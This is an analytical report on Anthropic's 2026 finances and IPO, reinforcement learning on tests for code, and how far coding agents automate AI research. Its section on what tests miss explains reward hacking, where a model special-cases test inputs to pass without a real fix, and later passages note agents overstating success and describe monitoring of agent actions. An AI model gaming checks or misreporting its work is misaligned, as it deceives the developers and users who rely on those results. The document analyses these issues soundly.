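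Parekh points to another $8.8 billion of losses from revaluing agreements to sell such notes. Excluding both items, Anthropic would have made a small profit. The net loss reached $104 billion by the end of September, including $94 billion in accounting charges, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Most of this loss arose because investors valued the company more highly, so it is poor evidence that customers pay too little.

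### Money raised and not yet spent

Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion in net cash in the first half of 2026. Capital spending, on things like equipment, took only $482 million of that, according to Tully (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. Financing brought in $110.8 billion over the same six months, 28 times as much as operations.

Anthropic had spent very little of its investors' money. Mowshowitz notes that the company had raised about $141 billion in its history and still had $131 billion. Over about five years, it had therefore spent roughly $10 billion more than its customers had paid it. Employees also took part of their pay in shares, which is a cost to shareholders that doesn't appear in the cash balance.

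The November share sale nearly doubled the reserve. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share. The company then sold the shares at $83 and received $91.6 billion from the public offering (Anthropic, 2026). Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, bought another $26.0 billion of shares at the same price. The price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), and the shares closed 17% higher on their first day of trading. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls the offering the largest IPO in history.

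If Anthropic's cash had not changed since June, the sale would have brought it to about $250 billion before fees. The new money was three times the revenue the company had earned from 2023 through September 2026.

Some of the $26.0 billion will probably go back to the companies that invested it, since they make or rent out the hardware that AI developers need. Google, for example, bought shares in a company that has promised to pay Google's cloud business about $121.3 billion. For a supplier, buying shares can work like a discount that helps secure a large order. Such an investor may care more about selling chips over the next few years than about whether coding agents earn back their cost.

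### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases totaling about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Earlier reports gave totals between $630 billion and $800 billion, because the October prospectus left the total blank. MarketWatch lists the payment deadlines, which readers can use to calculate yearly averages.

| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
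|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $69.8 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion | $116 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $447.9 billion | $30 billion |

This total excludes a further $150–175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

Some of the $895.4 billion can be cancelled. Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that Anthropic could pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion through 2029, but either company can cancel with 90 days' notice. Tully found that Anthropic can't cancel 70%, by value, of seven large contracts worth $630 billion. Many customers, by contrast, pay for what they use and haven't committed to keep buying.

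If customers stopped paying, $250 billion would cover these commitments for about two and a half years, ignoring salaries and all other expenses. Anthropic would need revenue of about $240 billion a year, three times its run-rate in October 2026, to spend $116 billion a year on compute while keeping that cost at 48 cents per dollar of revenue. Williams similarly concludes that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

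### Whose money would pay for more research

If Anthropic's researchers proposed a $1 billion experiment, the company could pay for it from its reserve, whether or not customers bought more that month. Nearly all of the reserve came from investors, so for now their money would pay for the experiment.

Chips probably limit the research more than money does, though. In the same quarter that Anthropic paid a premium for short-term compute, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to Nolan. Until new capacity arrives, extra sales could therefore take chips away from research.

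An extra $1 billion of sales also contributes much less than $1 billion to research because, unlike money from an investor, it comes with cloud fees and the cost of serving customers. At the second quarter's average, up to $480 million of it would go on compute. Serving customers should cost less than that, because the average includes research, but it could cost more if Anthropic had to rent chips at short notice. If half the sales went through cloud companies that kept 16%, their fees would take another $80 million, leaving about $440 million for salaries, research and savings.

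Customers matter more over a longer period. The reserve can't cover $116 billion a year for long, so a manager deciding now whether to book chips for 2029 has to count on future sales, or on investors who expect those sales. Expected revenue therefore already affects how much research Anthropic can do three years from now, even though it doesn't limit this month's experiments.

Because the contracts are fixed, Anthropic would still have to pay for most of its chips if businesses cut back on coding agents. It could give researchers the chips that customers no longer used, so lower revenue might speed up AI research for a year or two before a shortage of money slowed it down.

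### What persuades investors to pay

In May 2026, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion (Fiegerman, 2026, *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion*). Its run-rate revenue that month was $47 billion (Fortune, 2026), so the valuation was about 20 times run-rate revenue.

If customers had been spending $1 billion more a year, Anthropic would have been worth $20.5 billion more at the same ratio of valuation to revenue. The new investors bought about 6.7% of the company, and that stake would have cost them an extra $1.4 billion. Anthropic would have kept about $440 million of the extra sales over a year. By this estimate, revenue brings in about three times as much money through investors as it does directly, at least in the year of a funding round.

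That calculation uses an average ratio, and the ratio has fallen as the company has grown.

| Date | Raised | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Valuation per dollar of run-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | $9 billion (end of 2025) | $42.2 |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | $47 billion | $20.5 |
| November 2026 | $117.6 billion | $1.5 trillion | $81 billion (end of October) | $18.5 |

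The February ratio is too high, because revenue had already grown since December. Between May and November, the run-rate rose by $34 billion and the valuation by $535 billion. Up to $117.6 billion of the increase in valuation was new cash. The rest comes to about $12 for each added dollar of run-rate, well below the average. Revenue may not account for all of that, since investors' mood also changes. US share indexes were at seven-month lows when Anthropic's shares began trading, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

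Investors are paying mostly for revenue that doesn't exist yet. PitchBook, which analyzes private companies, estimated that a $965 billion valuation requires revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin of 40–50%. Fortune (2026) calculated in August that to be priced like other large technology companies, Anthropic would need annual profits of $59–79 billion at a $2 trillion valuation, or $44–59 billion at $1.5 trillion. Its adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was about $2.5 billion, or $10 billion a year at that pace.

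Coding can't plausibly supply all of this revenue. Menlo Ventures estimates that current business spending on AI, across all uses, products and developers, is about half the lowest revenue that PitchBook thinks Anthropic will need. Investors must therefore expect businesses to buy far more AI for other work. They have some grounds for this, since half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and Fried reports that these customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it in the third quarter.

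This gives cautious industries more influence over funding than their current spending suggests. Shareholders who invested in November may have been counting on future sales to banks that buy almost nothing from Anthropic today. If investors came to believe that banks, insurers and hospitals would never trust AI with important work, the valuation would be hard to justify, however well coding agents sold. For now, rapid growth in coding gives investors a reason to believe that other industries will follow.

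Some investors may also be betting on faster AI development. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", in which AI helps to build better AI. Investors who buy shares for that reason would see good coding agents as a sign of technical progress as well as a source of income.

Investors have little say in how Anthropic spends their money. The co-founders control 50.1% of shareholder votes on most matters, and a separate trust can elect a majority of the board. The shares sold to suppliers carry no votes. A shareholder who wanted more cautious development could not outvote the founders but could sell, which would make future fundraising more expensive. A large customer that threatens to leave may well have more influence over the product.

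### Developers with other businesses

Google doesn't need to sell coding agents to pay for its next model. Its parent company, Alphabet, makes most of its money from advertising. In April, Alphabet forecast capital spending of $180–190 billion for the year, according to the Miami Herald. That is about four times Anthropic's yearly operating expenses at the 2026 pace, although some of Alphabet's spending pays for data centers that its cloud customers use. Alphabet also agreed to raise outside money by selling $10 billion of shares to Berkshire Hathaway, but this would cover only about 5% of the planned spending.

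Meta can likewise pay for AI research out of its advertising income for as long as its management wants to and its shareholders tolerate it. A collapse in coding revenue would hurt both companies' plans to sell AI to businesses, but not their main source of income.

Coding revenue also reaches Google through Anthropic. When a business pays for Claude Code, Anthropic spends part of the money on compute from Google's cloud, and Google, Amazon or Microsoft may also take a fee on the sale. Companies that develop rival models therefore profit from Anthropic's sales, so coding agents affect AI development beyond the companies that sell the most of them.

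### What investors funded before coding revenue

Anthropic earned $41 million in 2023 and $386 million in 2024, too little to pay for the models behind the first version of Claude Code. Sales of Claude Code can't have paid for them either, because it came out in February 2025, after those models were developed. Investors paid for them. Some investors may already have expected programmers to be good customers, but they were not reacting to large sales.

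Frontier AI development didn't need coding revenue to get started. Investors put up about $30 billion before 2026 (the $141 billion total minus $110.8 billion from the first half of 2026), when Anthropic's revenue since 2023 came to only about $5 billion, much of it earned late in 2025.

In February 2026, Anthropic raised $30 billion in a single round (Fortune, 2026), as much as it had raised in its whole history before that year. Including the November sale, it raised about $228 billion from January to November, more than seven times the earlier total. Revenue also grew enormously over the same period. Revenue and fundraising are surely connected, but better models would attract both customers and investors, so the parallel growth makes the effect of revenue alone on fundraising look larger than it is.

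### What they would probably have funded without it

OpenAI's valuation suggests that investors would have paid a great deal even without coding agents. According to ArcaMax, they valued the company at $852 billion in March 2026, when it was far better known for ChatGPT than for coding. But OpenAI has since streamlined its operations to focus on Codex, so its managers seem to have decided that a popular chatbot was not enough.

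Suppose, for a rough calculation, that half of Anthropic's $47 billion revenue run-rate in May came from coding. Without that revenue, the company would have been worth about $480 billion at the same ratio of valuation to revenue, and selling the same 6.7% stake would have raised $32 billion instead of $65 billion. Slower growth would probably have lowered the ratio too. If it had halved, the round would have raised $16 billion. Anthropic could have made up some of the shortfall by selling a larger stake. In either case, investors would still have funded new models, but on a scale closer to 2025 than to 2026.

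Losing future compute would probably have been more serious. Anthropic's revenue made its promises to suppliers credible, but a company with a few billion dollars of revenue would have struggled to persuade them that it could pay $69.8 billion in the next year, let alone $895.4 billion by 2045.

Without coding revenue, Anthropic would have reserved fewer chips. Google, Meta and OpenAI would presumably have taken many of the chips it gave up, though manufacturers might have built somewhat fewer. The lost revenue would therefore have slowed Anthropic more than AI development as a whole. Google and Meta would still have used their additional chips to train new models, but they would have had less reason to train them for long, unattended work on code.

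## Why developers concentrate on code: demand, easy checking or research plans

Losing coding revenue would give Google and Meta less reason to train models on code only if they do it mainly for customers. Two other reasons are plausible. Programs can check code automatically, which makes it unusually good training material. AI developers also want systems that can do AI research, much of which consists of writing and running code.

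How much influence buyers have depends on why developers concentrate on code. If the main reason is that customers pay for it, customers could change what developers build by spending less or asking for something else. Developers would keep training models on code even after customers lost interest if they do it mainly because code is easy to check or because it fits their research plans.

### How a model learns from tests

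A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and each update makes the successful ones more likely. For code, developers can measure success with a verifiable reward, a training signal that a program can calculate.

The broken export button could become a training task in five steps:

1. The developer prepares a copy of the web application from before someone fixed the bug, with the bug report and some tests that fail because of the bug.
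2. The model makes eight separate attempts at a fix, each in a fresh copy. The attempts differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
3. A program runs the tests on each attempt. Suppose two of the eight pass.
4. Each passing attempt gets a reward of 1 and each failing attempt gets 0. The average is 0.25, so the passing attempts are 0.75 above average and the failing ones 0.25 below it.
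5. An update changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that attempts like the two successes become more likely and attempts like the six failures less likely.

In the simplest version of this method, the update moves the parameters in the direction

Σ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log pᵢ

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt *i*, r̄ is the average reward, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave that attempt. ∇ log pᵢ is the change in the parameters that raises this probability fastest. An above-average attempt has a positive weight, so the update makes it more likely.

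Nobody has to tell the model which steps helped. If it reads the error message before editing in most of its successful attempts but few of its failures, the updates will strengthen that habit over thousands of tasks. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls this kind of training the main new stage that developers added in 2025. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes him as writing that models trained this way learn to break problems into intermediate calculations without anyone showing them how.

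Training on tests probably pushes models toward finishing tasks alone, even if no customer has asked for that. Each attempt runs unattended, because training would be far too slow if a person had to approve every step. The reward also depends only on the final code, so stopping to ask a question doesn't raise it unless the developer has built a simulated user to answer.

The tasks must be neither too easy nor too hard. If all eight attempts at a task fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. If a model solves a task once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 1% of batches of eight will contain a success. Developers therefore need many tasks, and harder ones as their models improve. Open-source projects are a good source of tasks because they keep records of past bugs, fixes and tests.

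### Why code is easy to check

Suppose a set of tests takes 30 seconds on one processor. Grading a million attempts would then take about 8,300 processor-hours, or a little over eight hours on 1,000 processors. An engineer who spent 15 minutes on each attempt would need 250,000 hours. At $15,000 for 160 hours of work, that would cost about $23 million.

In a post quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy lists three requirements for this kind of practice: a new attempt must be able to start from the same point, many attempts must be possible, and an automatic process must be able to reward them. Code meets all three, but nobody can restart a negotiation with a real customer, the customer won't repeat it a thousand times, and no automatic process can reward the result.

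The best-known statement of this idea is the "verifier's law", proposed by the AI researcher Jason Wei. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easily its solutions can be checked. Wei also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. The table applies his five conditions to a bug fix and, for contrast, a business strategy.

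| Wei's condition | Bug fix with tests | Business strategy |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on what a good solution is | Mostly | Often not |
| Checking takes seconds | Seconds or minutes | Years |
| Many solutions can be checked at once | Yes | No, a firm follows one strategy at a time |
| The check closely tracks quality | Depends on the tests | Luck and competitors affect the result |
| Solutions can be ranked, not just passed or failed | Partly, by counting tests passed | Yes, by profit, but very late |

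The law is a useful rule of thumb, but Wei's evidence is too weak to support the law's wording. He points out that most benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far, but also that a hard-to-verify benchmark would have difficulty becoming popular. The record therefore contains few hard-to-check tasks and doesn't show how much slower progress on them would have been. "Proportional" also can't be taken literally, because no one has a unit for verifiability.

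Wei also observes that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. Checking a program by reading it is tedious, but once someone has written enough tests, checking any number of solutions is quick. An answer key does the same for a mathematics competition. Ease of checking therefore depends partly on what developers spend, and they have most reason to spend where they expect customers or their own researchers to use the result.

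In *Andrej Karpathy*, the transcript of a talk hosted by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Karpathy (2026) says that traditional computers automate what people can specify in code, while language models automate what people can verify. But he attributes the uneven abilities of current models both to whether a task is "verifiable" and to whether "labs care" about it. His example is a model that could reorganize a program of 100,000 lines but advised him to walk to a car wash 50 meters away, although he wanted to wash his car. That answer is trivial to check, so the model presumably failed because nobody had thought to train it on such questions.

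### What tests miss

Suppose the test for the export button exports three sample orders and compares the file with a correct one. An attempt that repairs the export code passes, but so does one that adds a special case to return the correct file whenever those three orders appear. Both get a reward of 1, so the update makes both more likely. The special case is an example of reward hacking, which means getting the reward without doing the intended task. If the special case is easier to find than the repair, it will appear in more of the passing attempts, and training will reinforce it more often.

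Developers can make this harder by generating new orders for each attempt, hiding some of the tests and preventing the agent from editing them. But programmers usually write tests to catch honest mistakes. Training reinforces whatever passes, so over millions of attempts the agent can find gaps that an honest programmer would never run into.

Even a test suite with no such gaps reflects someone's opinion about what the software should do. Keles, in a blog post on verification, asks whether two people would write the same tests for the same system. They almost certainly wouldn't. One might test what happens when a customer has no orders, and the other might not think of it. A model trained on the second person's tests can get full marks for software that crashes in that case.

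Tests also don't measure whether people can read the code. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy (2026) complains that agents' code is sometimes bloated, full of copied passages and brittle even when it works. He kept asking a model to simplify a small program further, and it couldn't. He suspects that training didn't reward elegance, or didn't reward it well enough, and sees no fundamental obstacle to rewarding it.

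Anthropic gave a more favorable account in June 2026. Many of its staff thought Claude's code had been worse than human code in late 2025 but had since become roughly as good. Their comparison included how easily another engineer could understand and build on the code. These are opinions about the company's own product, and not all of its staff agreed, but they fit Karpathy's view that the problem can be fixed.

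### Training without an automatic check

Developers have never relied on automatic checks alone. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that models trained heavily on verifiable rewards are still trained extensively on human feedback. In that older method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. This works for tasks such as writing a polite letter, where no program can determine the right answer. But the second model's predictions can be wrong, and an answer that sounds better than it is can receive a high reward.

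Known answers can partly make up for a lack of automatic tests. Kim's *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes coding tasks that come with their own tests from tasks where the developer has answers to a set of related problems, as in competition mathematics. A model can practice on the problems that have answers and then work on similar ones that don't. Some legal and medical work could fit this pattern, since old court cases have rulings and old patient records often contain a confirmed diagnosis.

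Developers can also use AI models as judges. Karpathy suggests that a council of them could probably give reasonable scores for writing. A judge does better with specific instructions. For example, a lawyer could list ten points that a good summary of a contract must cover, such as the notice period and the limit on damages. A judge model checks each point, and a summary that covers seven gets a reward of 0.7. If each list takes two hours to write, 10,000 contracts require 20,000 hours of lawyers' time. That is expensive, but each list, like a set of tests, can be used to grade any number of attempts. A summary could still cover all ten points and mislead the reader about which of them matter.

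OpenAI's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad is a prominent example of training that goes beyond automatic checks. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* reports that a team of three achieved the result in two months, using general-purpose reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify tasks rather than relying on software that checks a formal proof line by line.

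But an olympiad proof is hard to verify only in the sense that a computer can't easily check one written in ordinary language. Trained graders usually agree on whether a proof is valid, while experts would agree much less on whether a marketing plan is good. OpenAI's result suggests that training can work without a checking program when experts share a standard, but it is weaker evidence about fields where they don't.

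### How coding became a business

Programmers were paying for AI before coding agents existed. OpenAI first used the name Codex in 2021, for a model that was trained on public code and powered the original GitHub Copilot. Cursor later supplied much of Anthropic's early revenue.

Claude Code started as a tool for Anthropic's own staff. The company released a preview in February 2025, and most of the revenue came in 2026.

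Willison (2025), in a review of the year, dates the start of training on verifiable rewards to OpenAI's release of the o1 model in September 2024, five months before the Claude Code preview. Revenue from coding agents therefore can't explain why developers began training models this way, but expected revenue might, since Copilot's success had already shown that programmers would pay for AI coding tools.

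Demand explains much better what developers did once coding agents began to bring in money. OpenAI reorganized its operations around Codex, although it already had the most popular chatbot, and Cursor's maker began training its own models. Both companies were responding to a market that had grown very quickly. A developer that focused on code only because it is easy to check would have had no reason to reorganize its business around one product.

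### Why developers want to automate research

Anthropic and OpenAI can also use coding agents in their own AI research. OpenAI's stated goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimates a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

Competition is one reason developers concentrate on code. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it uses its AI to build better AI. By that reasoning, a developer can't safely leave research automation to others, even if it would prefer to go slowly.

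Anthropic's other stated reason is speed. It reports that handing more development to AI is already speeding up its work, and it expects large benefits for science and healthcare if the trend continues. It also warns that AI systems building their successors could increase the risk that people lose control of AI, and says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

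These statements are some evidence that research plans came first, but they don't establish it. A prospectus is meant to attract investors, and self-improving AI gives them an exciting reason to expect growth. Mowshowitz's description is one reader's summary of a very long document. Anthropic made its statements in 2026, when coding agents were already earning billions, so it may partly be giving a grander purpose to a product that was selling well. OpenAI announced its goal in October 2025, before most of that revenue but after coding agents had gone on sale.

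Some earlier evidence comes from a test Anthropic runs each time it releases a model. It gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing the same correctness checks. The earliest result Anthropic reports is for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, three months after the Claude Code preview and before most of the revenue came in. So by then Anthropic was measuring how useful its models were for AI research. But a company worried about self-improving AI would run the same test as a warning system, so the test doesn't show whether Anthropic was pursuing the ability or watching for it.

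Anthropic's legal purpose also gives it a reason, independent of this year's customers, to pursue more capable AI, though it doesn't require the company to start with code. The prospectus describes a public benefit corporation that must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a mission of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's directors must also consider the people its conduct affects.

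AI developers also employ many programmers. Even if no outside business had bought Claude Code, it could have paid for itself at Anthropic, where Claude had written more than 80% of newly merged code by May 2026.

### Cases in which the explanations disagree

Developers' focus on ordinary coding fits all three explanations because coding sells well, is easy to check and is useful for AI research. Other kinds of work have only some of these features.

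| Work | Easy to check | Large outside demand | Useful for AI research | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that passes tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Heavy training, fast progress |
| Competition mathematics | Mostly | No | Somewhat | Fast progress |
| Office work, law and medicine | Often not | Yes | A little | More uneven progress |
| Readable code | No | Yes | Yes | Progress came later |
| Puzzles with no practical use | Yes | No | No | Mostly left out of training |

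#### Mathematics

Few businesses buy mathematical proofs, yet AI developers put considerable effort into mathematics. Models went from winning olympiad medals to solving well-known open research problems. Demand from current customers alone would have given developers little reason to pursue this work.

Google's AlphaEvolve also shows the appeal of checkable problems. Wei describes it as a clever form of guess-and-check, suited to questions such as how to fit 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. A program can score every proposed arrangement, so the search can continue for as long as someone pays for the compute. AlphaEvolve has produced operational improvements as well as mathematical ones, so a developer can benefit from this kind of work without an outside buyer.

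Developers' work on mathematics is evidence that easy checking attracts effort, but they had other motives too. A medal is good publicity, and developers may hope that practice in mathematics improves a model's reasoning in other fields, including AI research. The mathematics effort took three people two months, not counting the models and compute they started with, whereas coding agents became the main product of entire companies. Easy checking seems to be enough to get a field into a model's training, but demand has more influence on how much the developer then spends on it.

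#### Office work, law and medicine

Menlo estimates that businesses spend nearly three quarters as much on chatbots and assistants for employees as on coding. Developers have even more reason to care about what these businesses might spend later, because the developers' valuations depend on revenue that coding alone can't supply. If demand were all that mattered, models should have improved at office work about as quickly as at code.

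Karpathy reports that models excel in checkable fields such as mathematics and code, and tend to stagnate outside them. Some medical claims are slow to check, which helps explain the difference. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which someone could propose in a moment but would need years to test. A legal argument may never be clearly tested if the two sides settle out of court.

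This supports the easy-checking explanation, but slow sales in medicine or law are poor evidence for it. A colleague can reject a bad pull request before it does any harm, while a wrong dose may reach the patient, so hospitals could be slow to use agents even if training them were easy. Comparing what developers spend on training tasks in each field would be more informative. Developers don't generally publish these figures, so outsiders can't tell whether models lag in law because training is difficult or because developers have invested less in it.

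#### Readable code

Whether code works and whether engineers can maintain it make a cleaner comparison, because the customers and the tool are the same for both. Engineers want both qualities, and AI developers need both for their own research, but tests check only whether the code works. If demand or research plans alone had determined what improved, the two qualities should have improved together.

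Agents could write working code before they could write clean, readable code. Karpathy noticed in December 2025 that he had almost stopped correcting agents' code, but months later he still found some of it ugly. Anthropic staff had the impression that agents' code became as readable as human code only around the middle of 2026. The lack of good checks for these qualities therefore seems to have delayed progress despite strong demand, though perhaps by less than a year.

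#### Puzzles nobody needs

Karpathy argues that code got more training environments partly because it is worth more in the economy, not only because it is easy to check. He thinks developers have left many other checkable tasks out of training because the resulting skills would be of little use.

Chess is a partial exception. OpenAI's models became much better at it between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Karpathy attributes this to a large amount of chess data that someone at OpenAI decided to add. He is relying on public reports rather than his own knowledge of the decision. If he is right, a skill with no obvious customers improved because someone there chose to add data for it, so some of what models can do may depend on individual preferences.

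### How the causes reinforce one another

The same training task can serve both customers and researchers. A bank with a slow payment system can use a model that speeds up a program without breaking its tests, and Anthropic tests Claude on the same skill using AI training code. Revenue from the bank can therefore pay for tasks that also make the model better at AI research.

Better coding agents also make checking cheaper. Suppose an engineer is paid $15,000 for 160 hours of work and needs four hours to prepare one training task, including its tests. Preparing 100,000 tasks would then cost $37.5 million. If an agent prepares them and an engineer spends half an hour reviewing each one, the engineers' time costs $4.7 million. At that price, a developer can afford tasks in fields where they were previously too expensive. However, the agent may write weak tests, and the engineer may not notice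 them in half an hour.

Code review is another need that customers and AI researchers share. Anthropic has found that its engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and the same bottleneck limits its customers' gains. The company now has Claude check every proposed change for bugs and security flaws. A retrospective analysis found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's chatbot website. Such a reviewer saves both groups time, and a better one could also supply a reward in training for qualities that tests miss. But training with the current reviewer, which misses about two thirds of such bugs, would leave plenty of room for reward hacking.

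If demand for coding agents fell, developers would have less money for this training, but they would still have tasks that are easy to check and could still use the resulting models in their own research. Their models would probably keep getting better at working alone on code, but more slowly.

Buyers who want closer supervision have more influence over the product than over the model's training. They can demand approval prompts, audit records and stricter default settings, which a developer can add to a finished model. The model would still have learned from attempts in which no person approved its actions.

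## How far commercial coding skill carries over to AI research

Practice at fixing bugs helps a model do AI research only where the research resembles fixing bugs. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers, who expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Most also predicted that AI systems able to pass the engineering tests of the time would significantly speed up AI research. Two years later, AI developers' own records and a few outside tests give some idea of how accurate both predictions have been.

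### The tasks that make up AI research

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model learns faster if it trains on easy tasks before hard ones. The researcher must decide whether the question is worth the time and chips, and then design an experiment, such as training three small models on tasks in order of difficulty and three on the same tasks in random order. Someone has to write the code that sorts the tasks. The six training jobs run for days, and some crash and need repairs. The researcher then judges whether the difference between the two groups is more than chance, and whether it would hold for a much larger model.

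A commercial coding agent can already sort the tasks, since that is a small programming problem with a clear test. Repairing a crashed job is also close to what customers pay for, because it means reading error messages, changing a setting and trying again. Work for customers gives agents much less practice in choosing a research question.

Epoch AI divided the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks in six categories and rated each task from 0 to 5 by how much current AI automates it. OpenAI now uses these categories to classify its agents' work, and Anthropic uses an automation scale from Epoch. The table is coarser and summarizes the evidence discussed below.

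| Part of the research | What agents did by late 2026 | Closest work for customers |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Little | Deciding which product to build |
| Designing experiments | Did well with a fixed goal, poorly when they had to invent a method | Comparing two versions of a web page |
| Writing code | Most of it, but often failed at code for serving models | Writing code |
| Running and repairing jobs | A growing share | Keeping a live service running |
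| Interpreting results | Some analysis, but sometimes overstated their success | Analyzing sales data |

### Anthropic's own use of Claude

In its prospectus, Anthropic reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. The May figure of more than 80% counted only merged code, so a different definition may explain part of the rise.

Engineers may be only modestly more productive even when AI writes 90% of their code. In October 2025, Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guessed that such engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of little value. Anthropic's figures for code volume support this caution. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The prospectus gives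 a factor of more than 45 for code contributed in the third quarter. If both figures measured the same thing, engineers would have become almost six times as productive in three months.

In March, Anthropic also asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model compared with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had criticized an earlier staff survey, from Anthropic's February risk report, as weak evidence about risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. In METR's own trial, developers were wrong even about whether AI had saved them time.

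Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a broader measure. It estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff and agents did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. "Led" means that the agent does most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervise. Claude at least collaborated on over 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

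The 26% figure is therefore one model's estimate of its own contribution. It may also be too high because it relies on written records, which miss unrecorded conversations between researchers about which ideas to drop. Those conversations are probably among the least automated work in the company.

Anthropic's agents work with little direct human supervision. In August, monitoring software checked more than a billion of their decisions before they took effect and blocked about 0.002%. Each week, a second system flags around 100,000 transcripts after the agents have acted, and people read about 50 of them.

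According to the prospectus, Anthropic's own use of Claude since April has been worth more at list prices than the company spends on personnel. The tokens cost Anthropic less than list price because it pays only for the chips and electricity. But while chips are scarce, internal use takes capacity that could have served customers, so the list price is a fair guide to the revenue Anthropic gives up, provided that enough customers would have paid it. Anthropic evidently wants coding agents for its own work enough to give up that revenue.

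### OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) reports that in October, agents working without help completed 46% of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing model-serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the 25% result as a weakness in core software engineering.

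Surprisingly, agents sold for coding do worse at writing model-serving code than at monitoring a training run. Serving code has to be fast as well as correct, and it runs across many chips on systems that outside programmers rarely see, so models have probably had little practice with it. Monitoring means reading logs and noticing when something looks wrong, which programmers everywhere do. How well commercial skill carries over seems to depend on how closely a task resembles customers' work, even among programming tasks.

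According to an earlier edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, the company measured success at the time with an AI classifier that looked for evidence of each task's outcome and estimated how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably removed many of the more open-ended ones. Researchers also choose what to delegate, so a success rate of 46% doesn't cover the tasks they kept. In the six months to July, more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

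OpenAI's researchers still use agents heavily. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of tokens a day at list prices, and by the November report the median was $2,400. Over 18 working days, that comes to $43,200, nearly 30 times what the top 5% of Claude Code users on the Enterprise plan spend in a month. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users reach $23,000 a day. In August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 hours of agent work for every hour of human work.

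In January, most of that use was for writing research and infrastructure code. By August, agents also did much more troubleshooting and monitoring, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of their output. Researchers posted fewer requests in an internal help channel. Several teams noticed falling attendance at their troubleshooting office hours, and one team ended its sessions to work on other improvements.

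OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also ran the post-training of a smaller model, Luna, after a short prompt. Post-training is the later stage that turns a model trained to predict text into a useful product. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol found suitable settings, selected the chips and ran the training script. Doing this unattended is impressive, but it is the part of research closest to ordinary engineering and did not require a new idea.

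### Tests of research ability

Anthropic tests how much a model can speed up AI training code, a task with a fixed goal and an automatic score. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading these multiples as speedups of real training, because they depend on how inefficient the starting code is. Comparing models is more meaningful and shows rapid progress at a task that closely resembles commercial work.

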